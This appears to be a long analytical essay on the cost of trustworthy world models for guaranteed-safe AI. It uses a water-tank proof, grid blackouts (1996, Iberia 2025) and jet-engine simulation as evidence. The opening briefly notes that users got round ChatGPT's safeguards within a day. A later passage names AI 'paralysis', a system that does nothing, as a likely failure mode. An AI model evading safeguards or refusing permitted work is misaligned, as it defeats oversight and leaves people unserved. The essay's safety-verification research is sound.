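# Digital Twins and Engineering Simulators as Evidence on What Trustworthy World Models Would Cost

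## Guaranteed-safe AI and the world models it needs

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a developer proves that an AI system will stay within agreed limits, or puts a firm upper bound on the chance that it will not. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They start from a weakness of testing, which can show that a system has a fault but gives little evidence that it has none. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months beforehand.

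A proof of safety in the physical world has to be about a mathematical model of that world, and it is no more reliable than the model. The cost of guaranteed-safe AI therefore depends partly on the cost of a trustworthy model. For decades, engineers and biologists have modelled power grids, jet engines, production lines and the human response to insulin, and people's lives have depended on some of these models. How much these projects spent, how long they took and how many tests they ran are evidence of what a trustworthy world model would cost.

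### Three components and a water tank

Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks, with a proof or a bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a water tank two metres deep. Write h for the water level in metres, u for the rise that the valve causes in one minute and d for the fall that the drain causes in the same minute. The world model is then one equation and one range:

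next h = h + u − d, with d somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05.

The specification is that h never exceeds 2. The proof uses the worst case the model allows, a drain that removes only 0.02. The next level is then at most h + u − 0.02, so a controller that always keeps u at or below 2.02 − h also keeps the next level at or below 2 metres. If the tank starts at or below 2 metres, the same argument applies every minute, so the level never exceeds 2 metres. The verifier only has to check that the controller satisfies this inequality, even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

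Suppose leaves block half the drain, so it removes only 0.01. A full tank that receives the permitted 0.02 will then overflow. The proof is still correct, but its assumption that the drain removes 0.02 is now false. Detecting this error requires measuring the drain regularly, since the mathematics cannot reveal it.

The range for d gives possible values without probabilities, and the verifier must cover all of them. If the real drain always removes between 0.03 and 0.04, the model is a sound over-approximation, meaning a simplified model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. The 2024 definition calls for this wherever feasible, and for the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. A wider range is easier to justify but can force the controller to be more cautious. An engineer who sets the lower limit for d at zero hardly needs to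 inspect the drain, but the controller must then shut the valve completely whenever the tank is full. In forum comments collected under *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, named paralysis, an AI system that does nothing, as the most likely way for the approach to fail.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from 0 to 10, where 0 gives no quantitative guarantee and 10 gives a proof short enough for a person to read. They say strong guarantees need a verifier from one of the top three levels. The weakest of those three checks a growing share of the possible cases, and the share still unchecked can be known at any time.

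### Six levels of world model

The same paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give if its builders succeeded. The right-hand column applies the ranking to the tank.

| Level | What serves as the world model | For the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | A controller trained on old logs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the water level by means nobody can read |
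| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by asking whether it gives enough credence to models of their own | A program that proposes many accounts of the plumbing, the hydraulic engineer's among them |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-written, that domain experts have fully audited | An equation and a range that the engineer has read and approved |
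| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | A proof that the range for d follows from fluid mechanics and the shape of the pipe |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof about the valve alone, since some possible world contains a cloudburst |

Dalrymple and colleagues divide the approaches into those that count as guaranteed-safe AI, those that may qualify or come close, and those that fail to give a high-assurance guarantee. Level 0 fails by definition because it offers nothing against which to prove a claim about outcomes. Level 1 fits poorly with their requirement that people can trust the model and, ideally, interpret it. Dalrymple later directed a research programme that aimed at Levels 2 to 4, which suggests that Level 2 is the minimum in practice. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by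 modelling its sensors at Level 5 and the people around them at a much lower level.

The 2024 paper assigns hand-built models, such as those behind aircraft and self-driving-car controllers, to Level 4 or 5. That rating seems too high. An engineer who writes a flight model starts from physics, but then adds fitted coefficients and simplifications, and trusts the result because it agrees with wind tunnels and test flights. Engineers rarely prove that the simplified equations allow everything the full physics allows. As the levels are worded, most models that industry trusts today are closer to Level 3 (audited by experts and checked against measurements), so their cost is evidence about the cost of Level 3. Level 4 would presumably cost more, and critics including Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that anyone can prove that much about the physical world.

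Even a perfect theory of physics would leave much to be learned by observation. The paper acknowledges that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law. Human behaviour is even harder to model, because an accurate model of a person would itself be an artificial general intelligence. The paper therefore proposes treating people much as the tank model treats the drain, by listing possible behaviours and requiring safety under each one.

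They also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, with the guarantee weakened accordingly. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible, and that every other safety strategy also rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. These are fair answers to the objection that such a model can't be built, but they don't establish what it would cost, and the paper's own examples suggest that the cost could vary widely. For translating a program safely from one language into another, the world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. For an AI system that gives medical advice, it is a model of the human body, and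 for one that designs interventions in the climate, it is a model of the climate.

### What goes into the cost of a model

In engineering, a digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. A digital twin of a water tank, for example, might re-estimate the tank's drain rate from its gauge readings. A high-fidelity simulator is a detailed model of a type of system, such as all tanks of one make, and need not receive live data from any of them. Fidelity means how closely a model's outputs match the real system in the respects that matter for its use, so a tank model can have high fidelity for overflow but none for water quality.

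Code verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, whereas formal verification proves that a system meets a specification. A program can pass code verification even if its equations describe the wrong drain. Validation catches that error by comparing the model's predictions with measurements of the real system. Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong the predictions may be and where the errors come from, such as the gauge, scatter in the drain tests, or rain that the model leaves out. All of these assessments apply to a particular context of use, meaning the specific question and conditions for which the model is trusted. Predicting whether a tank will overflow in a storm is a different context of use from predicting whether it will overflow in dry weather, and the dry-weather measurements may be no evidence that the model is right about the storm. In some industries,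 an authority then formally approves the model for a stated purpose, which is called accreditation.

The money goes on building, validating and maintaining the model. Building covers the equations, the code and the data used to set the parameters. Validation covers measurements and experiments, along with code verification and uncertainty quantification. Maintenance covers the new measurements, new parameters and, often, repeat validation needed when the real system changes.

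Of the three, validating is the easiest to underestimate, and a bound from Dalrymple and colleagues shows why. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tank runs through 525,600 one-minute steps in a year, so an ε of one in a million gives a bound of only about 59% for the year. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about two in a hundred million, or roughly one modelling failure in a century of operation. Although the model took only one line to write, establishing that figure from observation alone, with 95% confidence, would require watching the tank for some three hundred years without a failure, or watching a hundred tanks for three years without a failure and assuming that they all fail alike.

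Nobody validates a serious model that way. Engineers rely on known physics, test components separately, deliberately push equipment to its limits and add safety margins. These methods give them confidence without the wait, but each has drawbacks.

### Cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) describes Dalrymple's proposed Open Agency Architecture. AI systems just short of human-level generality would read about two million scientific papers and write a single formal model of the world at many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards. People would check the model line by line. Developers would then train a powerful AI system inside it and prove that the system avoids catastrophe there. Dalrymple, who proofread the post, agreed that this would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but believed it would cost less than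 the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's multi-billion-dollar particle accelerator.

Kolly and Segerie support the estimate with comparisons and offer no budget. They write that people have already made Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims, that AI systems will one day program such games quickly, and that the world model would be only a bit harder. The comparison covers building the model but not validating it, and the households in The Sims don't have to behave like real ones. Kolly and Segerie are much more cautious when they list the difficulties. The plan requires infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for reasoning about the worst case over a set of probability distributions, and nobody had yet run a simulation in it. Simulating even one room molecule by molecule would take too much computing power. It was unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model had to include.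 They also expected that the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year while the work went on.

A reviewer writing later beneath Kolly and Segerie's post called it "very implausible" that a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider. The reviewer's main worry was computing power. The plan also seemed to require formally verifying everything running on the computers involved, itself a large undertaking. The reviewer proposed an AI-run robot factory as a test case, as roughly the minimum one would want from such a system, and doubted that anyone could use the plan to build and run one with a proof of safety.

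Neither side put numbers to its view, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about scale. Dalrymple has also moved on from the plan, and a March 2024 note at the top of the original draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, describes it as largely outdated. The comparison is still a useful yardstick because it implies a budget of a few billion dollars for modelling everything from chemistry to society. If a trusted model of one aircraft or one national grid has already used a noticeable fraction of that sum, the estimate is probably too low, unless AI makes the work much cheaper.

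The 2024 paper makes a more modest claim. A thorough set of safety tests has to be repeated, and paid for, with each new AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that some guaranteed-safe methods would avoid this, because once people have good specifications and verification methods that scale, they can check each further system at a much lower marginal cost. The claim leaves out world models, which matters because their costs don't spread as widely. The cost of modeling the tank is spread over every AI system that might control that tank, but the reservoir upstream needs its own measurements. The cost of upkeep spreads even less well, because a model has to be updated whenever the world changes, whether or not anyone has a new AI system to check.

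### The domains ARIA chose to start with

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, funded the first large public test of these ideas. The programme, led by Dalrymple, had a budget of £59m, a small fraction of what a collider costs. ARIA changed its direction in November 2025, but *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, is still the clearest statement of how cheap and quick the approach would have to be.

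The thesis sets two thresholds. Developers using only AI with quantitative guarantees would have to take less than 15 years to reach AI that can defend humanity against rogue systems. In the meantime, the guaranteed systems would have to earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could earn. Both numbers come from a simple game in which two rivals each choose between mainstream AI and the guaranteed kind. Cooperation is no longer rational beyond these thresholds, on the model's assumptions. Dalrymple estimated that people at the time perceived the figures as 30 years and 3%, well outside the thresholds, and hoped a successful programme would show that the real figures were about 10 years and 20%.

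The arithmetic behind the game shows which threshold does more of the work. A developer who accepts the constraint earns a fraction a of mainstream income for T years and the full amount afterwards. At the thesis's discount rate of 5.33% a year, the share of total value that the developer keeps is

g + a(1 − g), where g = 1/1.0533ᵀ.

With T at 10 years and a at 16.9%, the thesis's own worked case, this comes to about 66%. At the two thresholds, 15 years and 5%, it comes to about 49%. From there, raising interim earnings from 5% to 20% lifts the share to 57%, while cutting the delay from 15 years to 10 lifts it to 62%. The shorter delay has the larger effect, so a world model that takes a decade to validate may be too slow to be worthwhile on this reckoning, even if it costs little money. The result depends on the assumed chances of an accident and of winning the race, and the thesis contains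 no estimate of what any particular model would cost to build or check.

ARIA wanted the domains for its early demonstrations to meet seven criteria, several of which select for low modelling cost. Dalrymple asked that the phenomenon be known in principle, with a solid scientific consensus and no great difficulty in measuring it, which removes the cost of doing the science and much of the cost of instruments. The phenomenon should also be predictable in principle and not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions, so that validation isn't hopeless. Some existing predictor or controller should already handle large cases, however roughly or expensively. In such a domain, somebody else has usually paid for a first model and collected years of data, so the new model can be measured against something. The problem should also come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to beyond present practice,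 so that a team can start small.

Two of the remaining criteria concern the value of success. The benefits should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the domain should need such high trust that automation is currently kept out. The trust criterion pushes costs up, because the domains that need the most trust also need the most validation. The last criterion requires data free of systemic bias, or a plan to deal with it.

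This is a sensible way to choose a demonstration, but success would be weak evidence of what trustworthy models would cost where the science is unsettled or the measurements do not exist. Some of the areas that the thesis lists as candidates barely meet the criteria. Weather is highly sensitive to initial conditions, and the course of an epidemic depends on how frightened people behave. Electricity grids meet the criteria far more easily, because the physics is well established, the equipment is heavily metered, and operators already rely on models. Even there, one of the tasks the thesis proposes for AI is keeping the network models up to date as households install rooftop solar panels.

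## Power grids: network models and blackouts

Electricity grid operators simulate the loss of a line or a power station in advance, then limit the flow of power so that the rest of the grid would survive it. Grids should be among the easiest large systems to model because their physics is settled and they have many meters, but several major disturbances since 1996 have exposed errors in the simulations. The corrections to those simulations give some idea of what a trustworthy grid model requires.

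### How engineers build a grid model

The model starts with the network. On a line with negligible resistance, the power that flows from one end to the other is

P = V₁V₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂) / X,

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends and X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The angles θ₁ and θ₂ measure how far each end has got through the alternating cycle, and power flows from the end that is ahead to the end that is behind. Similar equations cover reactive power, which surges back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Reactive power matters because of its effect on voltage. Equipment that supplies it pushes the voltage nearby up, and equipment that absorbs it pulls the voltage down. A program solves these equations for every junction at once, and a large grid has thousands of junctions.

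Each rotating generator adds a swing equation, which is Newton's second law for a spinning mass:

(2H / f₀) × (rate of change of f) = Pₘ − Pₑ.

Here f is the generator's frequency, f₀ is the grid's normal frequency, Pₘ is the mechanical power from the turbine and Pₑ is the electrical power that the generator delivers, both as fractions of its rating. H is the number of seconds for which the spinning mass could supply full power from its stored energy. If the turbine of a generator with an H of 4 seconds on a 60 Hz grid suddenly falls short by 10% of the generator's rating, the generator's frequency starts to drop at 60 × 0.1 / 8 = 0.75 Hz per second. As the generator slows, it falls behind the others in angle, so it delivers less power and they deliver more, which pulls it back. Groups of generators hundreds of kilometres apart can therefore swing against one another like weights on springs.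 The swings usually die away, which engineers call damping.

Damping depends heavily on controls and on customers' equipment, which need separate models. Voltage regulators, turbine governors, direct-current links, solar inverters and protective relays follow rules that a manufacturer designed and somebody on site may have adjusted. The manufacturer supplies a model of its product, or the plant's owner picks a generic one from a standard library and fills in the settings. Planners then merge these models into one database for the whole interconnected grid.

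*Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) reserves the term "digital twin" for a model that updates itself from live data and can control the real system. A grid-planning model does not qualify, because people collect the settings and update the database by hand, typically once a year. But it describes one particular grid and needs constant upkeep, so its costs resemble those of a digital twin.

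### Milliseconds and microseconds

A program solves all these equations in small time steps. Most studies of a whole grid use phasor simulation, which treats voltages and currents as sine waves at close to 50 or 60 Hz and tracks only their size and angle. The size and angle change slowly enough for steps of a few milliseconds. Electromagnetic simulation computes the full waveform on each of the three phases and needs steps of tens of microseconds or less.

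One simulated second takes 250 steps of 4 milliseconds, 20,000 steps of 50 microseconds (80 times as many), or 200,000 steps of 5 microseconds (800 times as many). Each electromagnetic step also requires more computation, because the program follows three phases separately and often runs a copy of the manufacturer's control software. Even if every step took the same time, using 50-microsecond steps instead of 4-millisecond ones would turn one night of studies into 80 nights.

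The extra steps are sometimes necessary because the fastest controls in a solar inverter react within a single cycle, which lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz. A phasor simulation takes only about four steps in that time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2025), which sets reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grids, accepts generic phasor models for the shared model of a whole grid. It recommends equipment-specific models for detailed studies, such as those planners run before a new plant connects.

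### The western outage of 10 August 1996

In August 1996, a 500,000-volt line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and flashed over. Its power shifted to neighbouring lines, and voltages in the area fell. Five minutes later two smaller lines went out of service, and thirteen generators at the McNary power station began to disconnect because their protection equipment malfunctioned. Power started to swing back and forth along the western grid about once every four seconds, and the swings persisted and then grew. Seventy-five seconds after the trouble at McNary began, the main lines between Oregon and California disconnected. The grid broke into four separate islands, and 7.49 million customers lost 30,390 MW of supply, roughly the output of thirty large nuclear reactors.

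Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, replayed the outage in a phasor simulation. They worked for the federal Bonneville Power Administration, which runs transmission lines in the region. They set the starting conditions from control-room measurements and used western utilities' standard planning database. The simulated grid stayed stable. Its swings died away, its voltages did not sag, and its frequency fell only 60% as far as the real grid's. The engineers had to correct five parts of the model.

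| Part of the model | In the standard database | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current link to California | Two terminals with simplified controls | Four terminals, whose controls reached their limits and fed the swings |
| Automatic generation control | Absent | Raised output at three power stations, which put more load on the remaining lines |
| Large steam turbines | Governors raised output as soon as the frequency fell | Many could take minutes to respond |
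| Voltage control on the lower Columbia River | Plant-level controls and limits missing | Limiters, control modes and one operator's intervention restricted the supply of reactive power |
| Customers' demand in the Northwest and Canada | Drew a constant current | Largely air conditioners and irrigation |

With these changes, the simulation came close to the recordings. At first, both the real and simulated swings stayed the same size. Just before the break-up, the measured damping was −7.62% and the simulated damping was −6.35%. Negative damping means that swings grow: each real swing was about 1.6 times as large as the one before, and each simulated swing about 1.5 times.

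The agreement is impressive, but the same event guided the corrections. Several corrections had independent support, since engineers could find out how the direct-current link worked and which plants were under automatic control. The change to the model of customers' demand had weaker support. After the other four corrections, the simulated grid still had too much damping, so Kosterev and colleagues replaced the assumed demand with a mix of motors and other equipment to improve the match. Another mix might have matched the event equally well but given different predictions for a cold evening. Western utilities adopted the changes for their studies of how much power the lines could carry, but only on an interim basis.

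The five corrections concerned which equipment was running, how its controls worked, what operators did with it and what customers had switched on. None of them changed the network equations or the swing equation.

### Testing that never ends

After the outage, the western utilities' coordinating council required baseline performance tests at power plants, with updates every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). The results feed directly into model validation. A grid with 1,000 plants would need an average of 200 tests a year for as long as it runs.

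These tests examine one plant at a time, and a set of accurate plant models can still form an inaccurate model of the grid. Allen and Kosterev (2013), in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, therefore recommended comparing the whole model with real disturbances. Engineers choose a suitable event, reconstruct the state of the grid just before it, run the simulation and compare the result with recordings from phasor measurement units, which measure voltages and currents many times a second against a common clock. Allen and Kosterev warned that without such comparisons a model becomes less accurate over time, as new generators and new kinds of demand appear and individually insignificant discrepancies add up to a significant error.

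Validating a model of a whole grid depends on which disturbances happen to occur. Nobody would deliberately cause a major blackout to test a model, so most evidence about extreme conditions comes from real events. Small disturbances are more common, but a model that reproduces them may still fail when controls reach their limits, as the direct-current link's controls did in 1996.

Engineers may never be able to fully validate models of customer demand. According to NASPI's *System Model Validation* (2013), Kosterev told an industry workshop that engineers could tune a demand model to reproduce past events accurately, but that it would predict the future response "only in principle, and not in detail". A city's demand is harder to validate than a power station, which has one owner and a manual, because it comes from millions of appliances in a combination that changes with the hour and the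 weather.

### Inverters that behaved unlike their models

MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* explains that a conventional generator's response to a disturbance follows largely from electromagnetic principles that engineers understand well. (MRO is one of the regional bodies that work with NERC.) This was a great advantage for generator models during most of the twentieth century. Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines instead connect through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current under software control. A programmer chose how such a plant reacts to a sudden drop in voltage, and a technician may later have changed that choice.

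Between 2016 and 2024, inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output in ten large disturbances that NERC analysed. The cuts totalled about 15,000 MW, two-thirds of it from 2020 onwards. According to NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), planning studies had not predicted these events. NERC's own studies also failed to reproduce them afterwards. This is worse than in 1996, when engineers could at least get a close match once they knew what had happened.

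In June 2024 NERC asked owners for the settings of their inverter-based plants and the models they had submitted to planners. Few had replied as the September deadline approached, and NERC extended it to November. It then compared the data for 150 plants with the shared models of the North American grids. The table shows how often the setting the owner reported from the field matched the one in the shared model.

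| Setting | Match |
|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% |
| How strongly it raises output when frequency is low | 46% |
| How strongly it cuts output when frequency is high | 30% |
| How far frequency must fall before it responds | 35% |
| How far frequency must rise before it responds | 33% |
| Voltage at which it starts its special response to low voltage | 27% |
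| Voltage at which it starts its special response to high voltage | 37% |

These figures do not show what share of models are deficient, and NERC did not calculate it. Some mismatches may be too small to matter, and some owners may have reported the field setting wrongly. Such reporting errors would also be a concern, because the field and model settings that the same owner entered in the same worksheet agreed only 35% of the time for the low-voltage threshold. The sample also leaves out owners who couldn't find their data, and their models may well be worse.

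NERC gave no cost per plant, but its account of the survey describes the effort needed just to find out what was already installed, before anyone compared predictions with measurements. NERC had asked for what it considered basic information and expected owners to have it readily available. Several large owners reported that even basic controller settings took considerable time to obtain. Some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the worksheet.

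In May 2025 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, which urges what it calls essential actions. NERC asked plant owners to obtain reports comparing each inverter model with measurements of the real product, to check that the plant they built matched the one planners had studied, and to track software updates, which can reset a plant's controls to factory defaults. Owners had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for not taking the actions. It had already found that owners were not following its voluntary guidelines.

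Reliability standards, which NERC can enforce, go further. MRO's *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* lists PRC-029-1, which requires inverter-based plants to stay connected through specified disturbances, and PRC-030-1, which requires owners to analyse and fix unexpected losses of output. A third standard, MOD-026-2, covers how models are checked, and its final industry ballot closed on 24 October 2025. According to Texas RE (2025), another regional body, the revised standard separates validation from model verification. Model verification here means confirming that the model's settings agree with the plant's documents, not code verification or formal verification. Checking documents should be cheaper than validation and would catch many of the mismatches in the table, but it would not catch an inverter whose software departs from its documentation.

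### What the Iberian inquiry found

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026) reports that the panel had 49 members and met 16 times, and that more than ten months passed between its first meeting and the final report.

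Two bouts of oscillations occurred in the half hour before the collapse. Operators damped them by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, but both steps raised voltages, which the Spanish grid already had trouble keeping down. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) identifies the direct cause as overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability. Engineers knew the physics of both, but a study of the oscillations alone would have missed the voltage rise caused by the steps taken to damp them.

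Renewable plants then made the voltage rise faster. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate the effect at a power factor of 0.98, where a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt it generates. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW within a minute, so they absorbed about 100 megavars less just when the grid needed them to absorb more. Plants then began to disconnect because of the high voltage, which reduced absorption further.

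The first large plant to disconnect, near Granada, did so when the voltage at its connection to the 400 kV grid was only 417.9 kV. That is within the 380–420 kV range used in most of Europe and well below the 435 kV that Spain allowed. Albustami and Taha note that a protective relay often measures voltage inside the plant or on the far side of a transformer, where the grid operator generally cannot observe it. A model that covers only the transmission network can therefore show acceptable voltages everywhere while relays a short distance away are about to disconnect plants.

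ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) also found that many protection settings departed from requirements or did not suit the grid. Some plants disconnected at voltages below the required threshold, and some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Rooftop solar systems were largely invisible to operators. Around 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected just before the cascade, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish why.

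Collecting the data was slow even for a panel with a legal mandate. In *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (ESIG, 2025), its slides for an October 2025 workshop, the panel reported significant difficulties in getting good data from several Spanish distribution companies and generators. These difficulties set back its timetable, and some information was still missing when it published its first report. By the final report, the panel had simulations good enough to test remedies. According to Power Magazine, these indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more spinning mass would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe.

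Several of the panel's recommendations address the work of rebuilding a model after a major event. The panel wants operators to share dynamic models and to have a standard procedure for saving a common snapshot of the European grid model immediately after such an event. It also wants a check of generators' protection settings and a permanent framework for exchanging data, so that investigators don't have to negotiate access case by case. All of its recommendations are voluntary.

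It is harder to judge whether better models would have warned the operators in time. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before the blackout. The next morning, the Spanish operator ran security assessments and concluded that it did not need to replace the unit for the rest of the day. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, notes that the reliability of such assessments depends on the quality of their models and how recently they were run. Control-room tools typically run every five or ten minutes, and Spanish operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, so the grid could change faster than the tools could update. EPRI also found no public report documenting which tools the Spanish control room used. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review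 and have an interest in how blame is divided between generators and the grid operator, although EPRI says that it assigns none.

Albustami and Taha propose a faster check that works with missing data. For each possible event, it estimates the voltage at every relay, puts bounds on the unknown settings, and identifies the plants whose data are too poor to support a conclusion. Their tests included a simulated grid with 2,000 junctions that reproduces the Iberian mechanism. In the tests, no plant that the method classified as safe disconnected within the period it covered. A safety proof needs this kind of caution, but the tests compared the method with more detailed simulations, not with a real grid.

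### Millions of small devices

A small amount of work on guaranteed-safe AI already addresses power grids. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project, linked to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Great Britain expects to connect millions of these devices over the next decade, too many for one central controller. The Oxford group uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many agents learn by trial and error to act together. It says that grid operators and the companies that pool such devices have been reluctant to adopt the method because it offers no safety guarantee. The group plans to build a graded set of test problems and a software platform, which it would then extend to ARIA's "gatekeeper", a component that lets an AI system act only within limits the gatekeeper can verify.

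The project's outputs so far include a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by adjusting the power their processors draw. Both results are about control, and neither provides a validated model of the grid. The harder modelling work is still to come, because household devices combine the two parts of a grid model that engineers trust least, customers' demand and small inverters. Network equations also can't predict when an owner will unplug a car early. PSAL Oxford gives no budget for the project.

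### Why settled physics did not make the model cheap

The failures in North America and Spain came mostly from wrong or missing descriptions of equipment. A formal proof that the simulation is a sound abstraction of electromagnetism would not have revealed that a steam turbine responds slowly, or that a relay near Badajoz has the wrong threshold. Such a proof would bring the physics up to Level 4 on the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use, but almost all the work of a Level 3 audit would remain.

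That audit is expensive because the planner who needs a setting does not own the plant, and the owner may have to ask the manufacturer. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* traces many of the modelling problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour. Faster computers would make electromagnetic simulation more affordable, but the simulations would use the same wrong settings, only with smaller time steps. A regulator that can compel owners to disclose and test their settings would probably improve the model's accuracy more. The cost of a trustworthy grid model therefore includes funding that regulator and the staff at planners and owners who answer to it.

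A safety proof could avoid relying on exact settings by allowing each plant a range of behaviour, much as the water-tank model allows a range for its drain. On 28 April, some Spanish plants disconnected below 435 kV, although the rules required generators to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A proof that took its range from those rules, the obvious source, would therefore not have applied that day. A wider range would have covered the plants that disconnected early, but operators would have had to run the grid more cautiously, and someone would still have had to inspect the relays to know how wide to make it.

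## Aircraft engines: simulation, test stands and certification

Engine makers avoid many of the problems that grid planners face. One company designs the whole engine, knows its parts and settings, and can run a finished engine on a test stand until it breaks. The large manufacturers have decades of measurements and time on some of the world's fastest computers. They still destroy real engines to satisfy regulators, and in 2023 one of them announced that certain parts already in service could fail much earlier than it had predicted.

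### Cycle models, averaged flow and eddies

The simplest model of a whole engine treats each component as a box. A cycle model stores how the fan, compressor, combustor and turbine behave at different speeds and pressures, and finds the operating point at which they fit together. Air that leaves one box must enter the next, and the turbine must supply the power that the compressor on the same shaft uses. Ignoring losses and the added fuel, this means that for each kilogram of air

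1.15 × (temperature drop across the turbine) = 1.005 × (temperature rise across the compressor),

where the two numbers are the heat capacities of hot exhaust gas and air in kilojoules per kilogram per kelvin. A compressor that heats air from 288 K to 800 K therefore needs a turbine that cools the gas by about 450 K. A laptop can solve a full set of such equations in a fraction of a second, but the answer is only as good as the stored behaviour of each box, which comes from rig tests or from more detailed models.

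To predict how a new blade will behave, engineers divide the space around it into millions of cells and calculate the flow through each one. In most design work, they average out the turbulence and represent its effects with formulas whose constants come from experiments. Kmec and Schmitt (2019) used this method in *Exploring the fitness landscape of a realistic turbofan rotor blade optimization* to simulate a fan blade like those in a small business-jet engine, with about 6 million cells. Each run took two to four hours on 32 processor cores. They left out the narrow gap between the blade tip and the casing to keep the calculation stable, and acknowledge that this overestimates the blade's efficiency.

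Large-eddy simulation calculates the larger swirls of turbulence directly and uses formulas only for the small ones. *Generative Modeling of Turbulence* (2021) reports a large-eddy simulation of a stationary blade from a low-pressure turbine. It took about eight days on 560 cores, or some 107,000 core-hours, compared with 64 to 128 for the averaged simulation of the fan blade. The ratio is roughly a thousand, but this is only a guide because the blades and grids differ.

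The choice of a low-pressure turbine was typical. *Large eddy simulation of a low-pressure turbine cascade* (2023) explains that many such studies focus on this part of the engine because its Reynolds number is low, around 100,000. To save more computing time, researchers often simulate only a slice from the middle of the blade and ignore the walls at either end.

### What a tenfold rise in Reynolds number costs

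The Reynolds number is Re = UL/ν, where U is the flow speed, L is the length of the surface and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. As the Reynolds number rises, the smallest eddies shrink relative to the blade, so a simulation that resolves them needs more cells.

Most of those cells are close to the surface. The eddies there are about ν/u across, where u is a velocity that measures friction, so covering a square of side L takes about (uL/ν)² cells. Friction falls slightly as the Reynolds number rises, with u² proportional to U² × Re^(−1/7). The number of cells therefore grows as Re² × Re^(−1/7), or Re^(13/7). If engineers replace the eddies nearest the surface with a formula for friction, called a wall model, the number of cells grows only in proportion to Re.

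Choi and Moin published both exponents in 2012. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, obtained the same growth in cells and added an estimate of the number of time steps. Finer cells need shorter steps, which makes the total cost grow faster than the grid. Their exponents give these costs for a tenfold rise in Reynolds number:

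| Method | Grid points | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation of every eddy | 112 times as many | About 810 times as much |
| Large-eddy simulation, flow near the wall resolved | 72 times as many | About 520 times as much |
| Large-eddy simulation, flow near the wall modelled | 10 times as many | About 14 times as much |

If the computing power a company could afford doubled every two years, it would wait about 18 years to simulate flow at ten times the Reynolds number with the wall resolved, and under 8 years with a wall model. More processors can share the extra cells, but they can't run the time steps in parallel, because each step starts from the result of the one before. A tenfold rise in Reynolds number requires about seven times as many steps with the wall resolved and only 1.4 times as many with a wall model.

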